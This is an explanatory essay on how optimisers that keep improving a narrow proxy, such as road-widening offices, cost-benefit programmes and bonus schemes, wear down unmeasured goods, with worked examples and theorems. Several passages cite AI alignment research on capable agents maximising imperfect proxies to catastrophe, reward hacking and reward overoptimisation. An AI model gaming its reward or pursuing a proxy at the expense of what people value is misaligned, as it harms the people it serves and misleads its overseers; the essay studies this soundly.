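# How optimising systems, including governments, can cause diffuse and cumulative harm

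## How does a single solution differ from a system that keeps optimising?

Optimisation is the search for the action that scores best on some measure. In *The Cult of Optimization*, published in The Ideas Letter, Phil Tinline traces its modern form to the 1940s, when the mathematician George Dantzig was at the Pentagon, trying to plan for the US Air Force with a desk calculator. Dantzig's method for finding the best of an enormous number of possible plans soon spread to industry and economic planning. One worry is that a system that keeps improving one number may slowly damage things that number doesn't measure, through steps so small that nobody objects to any of them.

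Suppose a city council considers widening one road. The work would save commuters four minutes each morning. It would also remove a row of trees and half the width of the pavement, and residents would hear more traffic. The council weighs these effects and votes yes, and we can assume this is the right decision. Pleased with the result, the council sets up an office to approve every widening that cuts travel time. After twenty years, the city has wide roads almost everywhere and very few street trees, and hardly any children walk to school.

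The council voted on a single solution, a proposal judged once together with its side effects. The economist Cowen describes cost-benefit analysis similarly: analysts take most of the world as given and ask whether one policy change would be desirable. The office, by contrast, is an optimiser, meaning any person, institution or machine that repeatedly searches for actions that score higher on some objective. The objective is the quantity it tries to raise or lower, here minutes of travel. An optimiser need not have intentions. GreaterWrong's *Optimization* counts natural selection as one because it systematically finds solutions better than the last. Repeated problem-solving is also common. An article from INFORMS (2026), the professional society for operations research, points out that nobody solves an operational problem just once, and that today's solution usually changes tomorrow's problem.

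Travel time is also a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what people want, presumably to reach work, shops and friends without much trouble. The trees and the quiet are unmeasured goods, which people value but the objective does not count. Diffuse harm is spread over so many people or goods that each share is small, such as a little extra noise in ten thousand bedrooms. Cumulative harm builds up over many actions, none of which causes much of it. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) treats this as a common predicament in ordinary life. Either kind of harm can occur without the other. Building one noisy road does diffuse harm through a single action, while smoking does cumulative harm mostly to the smoker.

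Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. People under pressure to move the number are rewarded for anything that moves it, even if it does nothing for what the number was meant to measure. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975. The popular wording, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a paper by the anthropologist Strathern (1997) on the auditing of British universities.

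### Road offices in real life

The road office is a simplified example, but American planners long worked in a similar way, using a method called "predict and provide". According to UC Davis' *Let's be Honest About Highway Expansions*, they used a model to forecast congestion twenty or thirty years ahead, assuming the network would not be expanded, and the state then added capacity wherever the forecast looked unacceptable.

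California's agencies used to judge the transport effects of new development by Level of Service, a measure of driver delay. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Evolving Use of Level of Service Metrics in Transportation Analysis* lists some of the consequences. New buildings on empty city plots added few cars but failed the test because the streets around them were already busy, while projects on the outskirts added many more cars and passed because they caused no jam nearby. A developer in the city might reduce the measured harm by narrowing the pavement and widening the road. Bus and cycle schemes also counted as harmful because planners presumed they would slow cars. According to Caltrans, the state's transport department, the effort to eliminate delay led to more road capacity and more driving. A 2013 law ordered a replacement, and the state chose total vehicle miles travelled.

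Widening a road may not even reduce travel time much. Goodwin (2026), in *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits*, a report for Britain's Department for Transport, confirms a finding more than thirty years old that extra road space makes driving easier for a while, which draws in extra traffic. The new drivers benefit, or they would not be there, but they delay everyone else and add to pollution. This harm can outweigh their benefit, although on an uncongested road the extra trips may do little harm.

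### The argument, premise by premise

The general argument runs as follows.

1. The objective leaves out some things that people value.
2. The optimiser can trade some of these unmeasured goods for a better score.
3. The optimiser keeps searching as long as such trades remain.
4. Each trade does too little damage for anyone to stop it.
5. Therefore the total loss can exceed the total gain.

Premise 1 is close to a truism, because leaving things out is how models become usable. *Rethinking Optimization* (2025) says that optimisation simplifies the world by focusing on particular variables and often neglects wider social and environmental effects, which it treats as a source of bad practice. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) give the example of a transit model that reduces a bus to a capacity, a route and a fuel level. Whether the omitted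 things matter is an empirical question, and sometimes they plainly do. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that minimises the cost of its cloth and so moves its contract to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The model looks the same whether or not the company knew about those conditions.

Premise 2 is empirical, and much depends on it. MacIver (2017) argues in *On Efficiency* that even a perfect process can only move effort around, so whatever goes into the target has to come from somewhere else, and that the slack optimisation removes was often useful in ways nobody had noticed. This seems right about a system already near its limits, but less convincing about a badly run one. If half the traffic lights in the city are out of step, the office can save everyone several minutes without losing a single tree. Serious trade-offs begin when these free gains run out, and a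 theorem on omitted attributes gives conditions under which they must run out.

Premise 3 is partly true by definition, since an optimiser repeats its search, but the definition doesn't settle how far the search gets. An office with money for two widenings a year will do less damage than one with money for two hundred, even if both follow the same rule. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper about artificial agents, contains a formal result of this kind. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect proxy brings about catastrophe, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, there is a proxy with only modest information that leaves things better than they are now.

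Premise 4 is a claim about institutions that will be true in some places and false in others. Residents sometimes block a scheme over one old tree, but official methods can also leave small harms uncounted. Goodwin reports that British appraisers sometimes assume that small projects induce no extra traffic, because the effect would be too slight to matter, and warns that this assumption risks bias. Appraisers who relied on it would predict no induced traffic from a road programme made up entirely of small projects.

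The conclusion is only that the loss *can* exceed the gain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly notes that the known ways in which proxies fail do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimisation always makes things worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that the outcome depends partly on how often the gap between the proxy and the true goal is extreme. If extreme values are more common in the goal than in the gap, picking options that score highly on the proxy remains useful. As extreme gaps become relatively more common, picking high scorers first becomes useless and can then become harmful. If the side effects of different measures point in different directions, they may cancel and leave the unmeasured goods largely intact.

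### Why good trades can make a bad system

Most people find the premises easier to accept than the conclusion, because it seems that if every trade is worth making, making them all cannot be a mistake.

A series of road widenings can't leave a city worse off overall if the council counts every loss, ranks outcomes consistently, and approves each widening only if it improves the city as the previous one left it. Each step then makes the city better, so the city must end up better than it started. Anyone who argues that individually beneficial widenings can add up to harm therefore needs to explain which of these conditions fails.

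The simplest failure is that the office leaves losses out of its accounts. It counts only the minutes saved, or it rounds every small loss to zero, so that a thousand small losses still add up to zero. A subtler failure concerns the baseline, the earlier or hypothetical state against which one measures a loss. Imagine ten possible road widenings, each of which would save travel time worth £3 million and destroy one of the city's ten parks. Residents would pay only £2 million to avoid losing any one park, because they could walk to another. Measured against the city as it is today, each widening gains £1 million, and the ten together seem to gain £10 million. But losing all ten parks is far worse than ten times losing one. Suppose residents value that loss at £60 million. The programme saves travel time worth £30 million, so it leaves the city £30 million worse off, even though each widening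 passed an honest test on its own.

*A Theory of Benefit Cost Analysis for Complex Regulatory Programs* (Hoehn and Randall, 1985) gives a general account of how valuing a policy's components separately can make the policy look worthwhile when its costs exceed its benefits. A 1981 executive order required US agencies to take major regulatory action only if the potential benefits outweighed the potential costs. In practice, analysts split a large policy into components, valued each as if it were the only change, and added up the results. But a household that might well pay $100 for each of a thousand improvements, considered singly, does not have $100,000 to spend on all of them. People's resources therefore limit the true benefits, while total costs keep rising if each component has some minimum cost. With enough components, costs exceed the true benefits, even though the calculated net benefit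 keeps growing.

In Hoehn and Randall's model, these errors accumulate over many proposals rather than averaging out. In a practical case on air quality, the usual method overstated total benefits by about 35 per cent and the benefits of particular components by more than 400 per cent. The result assumes that many proposals look good from the starting point, and it depends largely on improvements substituting for one another. Some improvements raise each other's value, as a bus lane and a bus service do, and the usual method may undervalue these as a package. Hoehn and Randall propose valuing the whole package at once, or valuing the parts in sequence, each from the state the last one left, as with the staircase.

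Repeated decisions can also change the evidence used for later ones. Laufer and colleagues discuss PredPol, software that used past crime data to recommend where to send police. Each recommendation might look optimal by itself, but police find more crime where they patrol, and the new records can lead the software to recommend the same places again.

### What a tenth of a per cent does

If a measure removes 0.1 per cent of each of fifty goods that people value, each good remains at 99.9 per cent of its old level. Few people would oppose the measure if it did anything useful.

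After 200 such measures, the goods are at 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent, of their original level. After 1,000, they are at about 37 per cent. They fall below half at the 693rd measure, which removes 0.1 per cent of what remains, just as the first did. An office that approves one measure a week would reach 200 in under four years and 1,000 in a little over nineteen.

These figures assume that losses are proportional, so that each measure takes 0.1 per cent of whatever is left, and that nothing repairs itself. If each measure took 0.1 per cent of the *original* amount, the goods would be at 80 per cent after 200 measures and gone after 1,000. With proportional losses and some repair, the decline would level off at about 91 per cent if each good regained one per cent of what it had lost between measures, and at about 50 per cent if it regained only a tenth of a per cent. Trees grow back at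 some rate, unlike a demolished terrace of houses. The calculation also assumes, pessimistically, that every measure damages all fifty goods. It tracks only quantities, although losing the last fifth of a city's trees may be much worse than losing the first.

### Three cases that people run together

The road office is a case of one optimiser acting many times. An extreme version is the puzzle of the self-torturer, which the philosopher Warren Quinn posed in 1990. Luke Elson, in the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), describes a device that passes current through someone's body and an offer of £10,000 a week to turn the dial up one notch, permanently. No single notch makes a difference worth £10,000, but enough of them cause agony. The person reaches that point because their preferences are circular. They prefer each setting plus the money to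 the one before, yet the last is far worse than the first. Chrisoula Andreou's *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* concludes that environmental destruction needs no conflict between people, since a single person or a perfectly united group could cause it. A single optimiser is at least in a position to keep a running total and stop.

When many optimisers each act once, none of them can change the total harm much alone. Elson borrows an example from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, of someone who takes a gas-guzzling car out for a drive for fun. The drive does no meaningful harm to the climate. Millions of such drives do, but a driver who learns the total and stays at home changes it by almost nothing. Knowing the total is therefore not enough, and the drivers also need a tax, a rule or an agreement, and somebody able to enforce it.

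A single action that affects many people can cause harm that is diffuse but not cumulative. For example, an airport might move a flight path once, so that 200,000 people hear slightly more noise. All of the harm comes from one decision, so one careful assessment could catch all of it. It is hard, though, to decide how much 200,000 slight annoyances weigh against a large benefit to a few people.

Real cases tend to mix these. A road office widens roads repeatedly, each widening spreads noise over thousands of people, and the drivers who fill the new lanes decide individually. National governments are in a similar position on climate. Each chooses one policy after another, as the self-torturer chooses one dial setting after another, and Elson points out that a medium-sized country that slightly reduces its flights makes a negligible difference to the climate.

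## Why does pursuing a narrow objective wear down the goods it leaves out?

The road office can remove trees even if nobody there dislikes them, because the trees stand where a lane could go and nothing in the office's objective counts against removing them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine*. When a system optimises many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell likens this to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got what he asked for, so even his food turned to gold.

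*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on GreaterWrong, points out that the remark is not obviously true. It is likely to hold if the system is maximising or minimising something, but it might not if the variables only have to reach some plausible value. For example, an office told to make the average commute as short as possible always has a reason to widen another road, but it could stop if it only had to get the average under thirty minutes.

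Even for a maximiser, the remark doesn't explain why a variable that the objective ignores would change at all, or why it would fall. If the objective ignores trees, felling one doesn't by itself raise the score.

### Goods that share a budget

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) answer this question with a mathematical model in which everything people value draws on the same limited resources. The model is about a human and a robot, but Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that it applies equally well to a school that cares about education but measures test scores.

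The model describes the world by L numbers, one for each good that people value. People's overall utility, U, and a cost function, C, both rise with each good. C cannot exceed a fixed limit, and once it reaches that limit, one good can increase only if another decreases. Each good also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

The optimiser tries to increase a proxy that depends on only J of the L goods. It changes the world gradually, passing only through states that the constraint allows, until the proxy reaches its maximum. If there is no maximum, the proxy rises without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the optimiser does this, so their main results hold however skilful it is.

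"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers care about four goods: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy that the service optimises. Utility is the sum of the four goods. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. As the service optimises the proxy, utility rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly. The same thing happens whichever two goods the designers choose to measure.

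Theorem 1 concerns where such a process ends. If the world settles at some final state, every unmeasured good is at its floor there. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that one unmeasured good, say quiet, were still above its floor at the end.
2. The optimiser could lower it slightly. The proxy would stay the same, because it does not depend on quiet, but some resources would become free, because C rises with every good.
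3. The optimiser could spend those resources on a measured good, say speed, and so raise the proxy.
4. The final state was therefore not the best one for the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that the optimiser had finished.

So the optimiser reduces quiet because doing so lets it gain more of what it is optimising for. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not treat this loss as a disaster in itself, since people might happily accept it if they care little about quiet, or if the quietest corner of the city is still tolerable at its worst.

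Neth observes that the proof does not assume that people value the measured goods. It therefore also covers a proxy that people chose only because it used to correlate with something they wanted. This gives one explanation of Goodhart's law, since the correlation breaks when the optimiser starts taking resources away from what the proxy was supposed to track. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that a positive correlation in some reference set of cases is limited evidence of an association and does not establish that maximising one quantity will maximise the other.

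### A hundred goods

A larger version of the sum-of-squares example shows how the losses build up. It has 100 goods, none of which can fall below zero, and the squares of their levels can add up to at most 100. Total value is the sum of the levels, and it reaches its maximum of 100 when every good is at level 1. Starting from there, an optimiser measures two of the goods, raises them equally, and takes what it needs evenly from the other 98.

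| Each measured good | Each unmeasured good | Total value | Unmeasured value given up for one more unit of measured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.998 | 99.99 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 99 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 80 | 7 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 28 | 49 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14 | – |

The first step raises the two measured goods by 10 per cent and lowers each of the other 98 by about 0.2 per cent. Total value falls from 100 to about 99.99, and hardly anyone would object. When the measured goods have doubled, the others are each down about 3 per cent and the total is about 99. When the measured goods reach five times their starting level, the others are down about 29 per cent and the total is 80. The proxy reaches its maximum when the measured goods are at about 7.07 times their starting level, with the other 98 at zero and the total at about 14.

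The squares make the losses grow steeply, because the more of a good there is, the more must be given up to add another unit. At the start, adding one unit of measured value removes one unit of unmeasured value. When the measured goods are at level 5, it removes seven, and at level 7 it removes 49. The objective leaves out these losses, so it rises by 0.2 every time the optimiser adds 0.1 to both measured goods. The first of these steps reduces total value by 0.01, and the step from 6.9 to 7 reduces it by more than 7.

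The losses here grow over time, whereas in the earlier calculation they shrank slightly because every measure removed a tenth of a per cent of what was left. The first ten steps together remove about one per cent of total value, so a council that judged the programme by them would have very little idea how much the next fifty would remove.

Measuring all 100 goods helps but does not remove the problem, because the objective must also weigh the goods correctly against each other. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study objectives that rise with every good people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. Their example is a restaurant run by an AI agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objectives of this kind still lead the agent to give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

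How much a wrong weight matters depends on the shape of the constraint. In the hundred-goods example, giving two goods double their proper weight is nearly harmless, with a total of about 99. Giving them ten times their proper weight lowers the total to about 68, still far better than the 14 that results from ignoring the other goods. Cross and colleagues also stress that they have shown only that catastrophic objectives exist, not how likely anyone is to end up with one.

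### Why things often improve at first

The hundred goods began in their best arrangement, so the optimiser could only make things worse. Real programmes usually start because somebody has noticed a shortage. Suppose the two measured goods start at zero and the other 98 at about 1.01, giving a total value of just under 99. As the optimiser raises the two neglected goods, the total rises, peaking at 100 when they both reach level 1. When they reach about 2, the total is back where it began, and it then declines as before. An office that kept following the same rule would do some good, then undo it, and then do serious harm.

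Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this turn with a good's "sensitivity", which is the rate at which utility rises with the good divided by the rate at which cost does. Roughly, it is how much people gain from spending a little more of the shared budget on that good. Moving resources to the measured goods is worthwhile while their sensitivity is higher than that of the unmeasured ones. In the example, a good's sensitivity falls as it becomes more plentiful, so the gains run out. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime in which raising the proxy strictly lowers the true reward. In the example, this regime begins as soon as the measured goods pass level 1.

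Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising a proxy made up of the most sensitive goods will raise utility near the starting point, but only if the optimiser is efficient, meaning roughly that it does not reduce unmeasured goods needlessly. A wasteful recommendation service could greatly reduce diversity for a little extra revenue, and so do harm from the start. If an optimiser might behave like this, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

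### How bad can it get?

In the hundred-goods example, the optimiser can't push total value below about 14. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which there is no such limit. For any level of utility, optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually leave people below it if some unmeasured good can fall low enough.

The condition is called compactness. For any level of utility, the states that the resource constraint allows and that are at least that good must form a set that includes its edges and is limited in every direction. Anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must therefore eventually reach a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition is necessary and sufficient for their result.

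The sufficiency half of the proof resembles the proof of Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy score among the feasible states that are at least as good as the chosen level. From there, the optimiser can lower an unmeasured good a little further, if its floor permits, and use the resources to raise a measured one. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than any of those states, so it must be worse than the chosen level. An optimiser that pushes the proxy towards its maximum will eventually score higher than all of them, so it will also end up below the chosen level.

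The compactness condition does not always hold. Suppose the 100 goods could be exchanged one for one at every level, and people cared only about the total. A hundred units split between two goods would then be worth as much as one unit of each of the hundred, and pursuing a narrow objective would do no damage. Neth gives a case in which the unmeasured good uses as much of the budget as the measured one but is worth only half as much to people, so putting everything into the measured good is still the best policy. Compactness becomes plausible when people want some of everything and each extra unit of a good brings less benefit or uses more resources. Trees, quiet, safety and speed seem to fit that description fairly well.

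### When attention is the budget

Economists had found a version of this mechanism among employees three decades earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills the tests measure, and argued that a fixed wage would be better. Teaching either kind of skill takes up the same limited time and attention.

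In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some. The worker earns a fixed sum plus a bonus that depends on measured results. A bigger bonus brings more effort to the measured task, but it may draw effort away from the others. This happens when the tasks are substitutes, which *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains as effort on one task making further effort on another harder. For instance, an hour of test practice makes an hour of discussion harder to fit in.

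For a teacher with one measured and one unmeasured task, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus rate:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The C terms describe how the teacher's personal cost of effort changes, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort that one unit of measured effort displaces. The numerator is therefore the benefit of extra test practice minus the benefit of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus further when scores are noisy (σ²) and the teacher dislikes risk (r).

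Suppose an extra hour of test practice is worth £10 but displaces half an hour of discussion, which is worth £16 an hour. Ignoring noise, the best bonus is £2 for each hour of practice, because the lost discussion is worth £8. If discussion is worth £24 an hour, the formula gives minus £2. Fining teachers for good scores would presumably encourage them to produce bad ones, so the sensible bonus is zero. That can be the case even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

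Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done without any such care is worth nothing. If the builder can switch effort freely between punctuality and care, any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the builder to put all effort into finishing on time, so a fixed wage is the best contract. This result depends heavily on the assumption that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide their effort as the employer asks. That seems reasonable for many teachers and builders, but a fixed wage would get no work from someone who does nothing unless paid by results.

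Some evidence fits the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that piece rates are relatively rare in manufacturing, and that firms using them often monitor quality carefully. They also cite research on the electronics industry, where firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent representatives, when individual sales were hard to measure. Other explanations could also account for both findings. Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves mention another possible reason for the lack of deadline bonuses in home building: clients often change the design halfway through, which would void the deadline.

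An employer can therefore encourage unmeasured work by rewarding measured work less. The employer can also split the jobs, so that one person does the easily measured tasks for a strong bonus and another does the rest for a fixed wage. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask result to AI systems, treating the AI system as the worker and its designer as the employer.

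### Limits on how far a good can fall

Both theorems describe the outcome if the optimiser continues to the end, and how bad that outcome is depends on the floors. Neth illustrates this with two goods, happiness and beauty, where each extra unit of either doubles the resources that good requires. The best mix has about 3.3 of each. Maximising happiness alone produces about 4.25 of it and no beauty. If people began with 3 of each, their total falls from 6 to 4.25. If they began with 2 of each, it rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, because beauty could not fall below zero. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not by itself determine whether people end up worse off than they started.

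Neth also argues that compactness is too strong a condition, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. One could take a case that meets the condition and compress its utility scale into the range from 0 to 1, keeping every outcome in the same order. Compactness would then fail, even though nobody's preferences had changed and the optimiser would act exactly as before.

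Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It holds if some unmeasured good is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that good at its minimum is worse than today's. Theorem 1 then implies that optimising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they are now. Neth's example is a university department that counts publications. The department might gain by publishing more papers that are slightly less significant, but if significance fell to its minimum, no number of papers would make up for it.

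This works well for one essential good but less well for diffuse harm, where no single good may be essential. In the version of the hundred-goods example where the measured goods start at zero and the total starts just under 99, a world that completely lost any one of the other 98 goods could still reach 99.5. Actual Balance therefore fails, but the optimiser still ends at 14. A looser condition is enough, because under Theorem 1 all the unmeasured goods fall to their floors together. People need only be sure that losing all of them would be worse than the present. It is much easier to believe this about a city's trees, quiet and pavements together than to believe that any one street tree is indispensable.

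### When the unmeasured good is useful

The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that having less of an unmeasured good always frees resources, but sometimes it reduces them. Pupils who never rest may do badly in tests, and a factory that neglects its machines will eventually produce less. An optimiser that accounted for this would protect rest and maintenance to improve its own score.

Such tasks are complements, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ in the multitask formula is negative. Strong incentives are then a good idea. If an hour of test practice made teachers do half an hour *more* of the discussion worth £16 an hour, the best bonus would be £18 instead of £2.

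But a good left out of the objective is protected only as far as it serves that objective. If test scores are highest when children have two hours of play a week, a school that maximises scores will allow two hours, even if the children and their parents would prefer ten. Protection also depends on who gets the benefit, and when. A worker on piece rates gains little from looking after someone else's machine. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus. Franchisees also keep the long-term value of the business, so they have a reason not to wear it out.

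### Stopping early

Most real optimisers stop long before the proxy reaches its maximum, because money runs out or there is an election. In the hundred-goods example, stopping at level 2 limits the loss to about one per cent, and if the measured goods started at zero, stopping at level 1 achieves the whole gain. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* has a similar result for agents with limited capabilities, which it calls "Goldilocks' Law".

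Neither theorem shows how soon the harm arrives. Neth acknowledges this and adds that the speed depends on assumptions about the route the optimiser takes, which the model does not make. Other forces may also keep the unmeasured goods from falling all the way. The argument is therefore strongest for optimisers that are powerful, persistent, or both. Stopping at the right moment is hard because the objective is still rising when total value begins to fall, and some of the damage may appear only years later.

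### Goods that do not compete

This mechanism only operates when goods share a budget. If the 98 unmeasured goods had their own resources, which the optimiser could not use, it would gain nothing by lowering them, and they could stay at level 1 indefinitely. Even goods that share a budget don't compete while some of it is being wasted, as with the city's badly timed traffic lights. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* describes a geometric account of the same idea, in which the best policy for the proxy and the best policy for people diverge once optimisation reaches an edge of what is possible where the proxy and people's interests conflict.

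Competition also matters for the statistical view of proxies, which treats the gap between a proxy and the true goal as random error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that this error does not lead to overoptimisation if it is independent of the true goal and very rarely extreme. A shared budget breaks that independence, because the resources used to raise the proxy are taken from the other goods.

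Without a shared budget, a road office would have no reason either to fell trees or to spare them. Its schemes would still affect things it did not measure, but these effects would be accidents rather than trade-offs, and some might be improvements.

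## Do the side effects of many policies cancel out or add up?

If side effects are accidents, some of them should be good, and a government that adopts hundreds of policies might expect the good and bad side effects roughly to cancel out. Economists defend cost-benefit analysis with a related argument, which begins with the Kaldor-Hicks test. A policy passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off, although they don't have to pay that compensation. If a society adopts every policy that passes, and the losses fall on different people each time, nearly everyone should end up ahead, even though any one policy can seem unfair to those who lose from it.

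*Harming Irreparably*, a critique of the test, finds versions of this argument in Hicks (1941) and Polinsky (1972). In Polinsky's version, a single policy change can leave someone worse off, but if there are many changes and their effects fall more or less at random, the chance of being worse off overall approaches zero. The economist Deirdre McCloskey acknowledges that cars put American blacksmiths out of work, but argues that a society that forbade every innovation that hurt anyone would have stayed at $3 a day instead of reaching $137.

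If each policy's losses fall on people at random and its average effect is a gain, most people will be better off after many policies. Suppose each policy gives £30 to a new random half of the population and takes £20 from the other half. After one policy, half the people are worse off overall. After 100 policies, only about 2 per cent are, and after 400, fewer than one in 10,000. The average total gain grows in proportion to the number of policies, by £5 each time, while the differences due to luck grow only with the square root of that number.

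In *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, Zerbe and Scott simulated a more realistic version. They gave the benefits of each project to randomly chosen people and divided the costs according to shares of US income tax. After about 20 projects, around 90 per cent of people were ahead. The figure rose no further because the top tenth of earners paid about 70 per cent of the costs and were no more likely than anyone else to benefit. With costs divided equally, everybody came out ahead in most simulations. Even when each project had a 40 per cent chance of costing more than it was worth, an average of 78 per cent of people came out ahead.

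### What the argument assumes

The argument requires the losers to vary from policy to policy. If the same half of the population lost every time, they would be £8,000 worse off after 400 policies and the other half would be £12,000 better off. Zerbe and Scott tested a milder kind of favouritism, in which each win improved a person's odds of winning again and each loss worsened them. When these adjustments were under 10 per cent, at least nine people in ten still came out ahead in 91 per cent of simulations. When they were under 30 per cent, this happened in 60 per cent of simulations. The argument therefore holds under modest favouritism, but not if the same neighbourhoods always get the motorway.

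Each loss must also be small enough to recover from. Polinsky assumed that no single loss would "bankrupt" anyone, and that neither would a build-up of losses "none of which would be sufficiently detrimental alone". The second assumption excludes one of the main forms of cumulative harm. *Harming Irreparably* objects that money cannot make up for some losses, such as the loss of a community or a way of life. If that is right, a later gain in income would not cancel them.

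Most importantly for unmeasured goods, the test has to count every effect. In Zerbe and Scott's model, people's outcomes are the benefits they receive minus the taxes they pay. The average project was still worthwhile even in the simulations with mistakes, so they do not show what happens when analysts consistently miss a harm.

Suppose that every policy in the £30 and £20 example also takes away quiet worth £6 to each person, and nobody counts this loss. The average policy now makes people £1 worse off. After 400 policies, only about one person in five is better off, and that proportion tends to fall as the government adopts more, until nearly everyone is worse off. Spreading gains and losses across many policies made nearly everyone better off in the original example only because the average policy was beneficial.

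### Four hundred policies

Whether hidden effects cancel out therefore depends on their average. Suppose there are 400 policies, each with a visible gain of 1 and a hidden effect with a standard deviation of 3, so that a typical hidden effect is larger than the visible gain. We assume for now that the hidden effects are independent.

If the side effects average zero, the policies have a total value of about 400, with a standard deviation of 60 (3 times the square root of 400). Many individual policies would do more harm than good, but the programme as a whole would almost certainly succeed.

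If the hidden effects average −1.2 instead, the expected total is −80, again give or take 60. The government still records a gain of 400.

It would be very hard to tell these two situations apart by looking at one policy. If the hidden effects follow a bell curve, about 63 per cent of policies do more good than harm in the first situation and about 47 per cent in the second. A careful study of a single road or tax might find a large benefit or a large loss in either situation.

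Averaging the hidden effects of many policies makes it clear whether they cancel out or add up. If the effects have a standard deviation of 3, the average over 400 policies has a standard error of 3 divided by the square root of 400, or 0.15, so an average of −1.2 is eight standard errors below zero. With only 25 policies, the same average would still be two standard errors below zero. But this requires someone to go back and measure the hidden effects, at least roughly, without a bias common to all the measurements, such as rounding every small harm down to zero.

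Hidden effects also cancel out less when they are not independent. Four hundred road schemes might all rely on the same traffic forecast, or all encourage people to own a car. If each pair of hidden effects had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the total would rise from 60 to about 380. Even if the hidden effects averaged zero, the programme would then have roughly a 15 per cent chance of doing net harm, and adding more policies of the same kind would barely reduce that chance.

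### Picking the best-looking option

Hidden effects could average zero across all possible proposals but less than zero across the ones that governments adopt. This is because governments choose proposals that look good, and a proposal can look good partly because someone has overestimated it.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their simplest example, quoted in the online reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all truly worth zero. Each of the analyst's estimates is right on average but has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85.

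Suppose a council estimates the value of ten proposals and picks the one with the highest estimate. The true values follow a bell curve around zero with a variance of 1, and the estimates add independent errors that also have a variance of 1. The highest estimate averages about 2.2. Since true values and errors vary equally, each accounts for half of that on average, so the chosen proposal's true value averages about 1.1.

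This is disappointing but not harmful, because a proposal picked at random would have been worth zero on average, and the council gained 1.1 by choosing the one that looked best. Considering more proposals would help further. The best-looking of 10,000 would have an average estimate of about 5.4 and an average true value of about 2.7.

The curse can still lead to a loss if the council funds the proposal because of the inflated estimate. If the proposal costs 1.5, which the estimates leave out, it seems worth funding at 2.2 but isn't at 1.1. Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as noisy and combining it with a prior estimate, meaning what one would have expected before the analysis. For this council, that means halving every estimate. The same proposal still ranks first, but its corrected estimate shows that it isn't worth 1.5. When some estimates are less reliable than others,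 the correction can also change the ranking, because it reduces the least reliable ones most.

The problem is smaller when the options differ more in true value, because errors rarely change which option comes top if one is clearly the best. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some faulty simulation results in the original paper, but the expected disappointment still shrank as the true values moved further apart.

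### When disappointment becomes harm

The ratio that separates the two is the average hidden loss per extra unit of visible gain. For the council choosing among ten proposals, the ratio is a half, since an estimate of 2.2 comes with an average shortfall of 1.1. With independent errors and bell curves centred on zero, the ratio equals the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the estimates. This is always below one, so a higher estimate still means a better result on average, however noisy the estimates are.

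Harm requires a ratio above one, and a trade-off between the score and an unmeasured good can produce it, as in the hundred-goods example.

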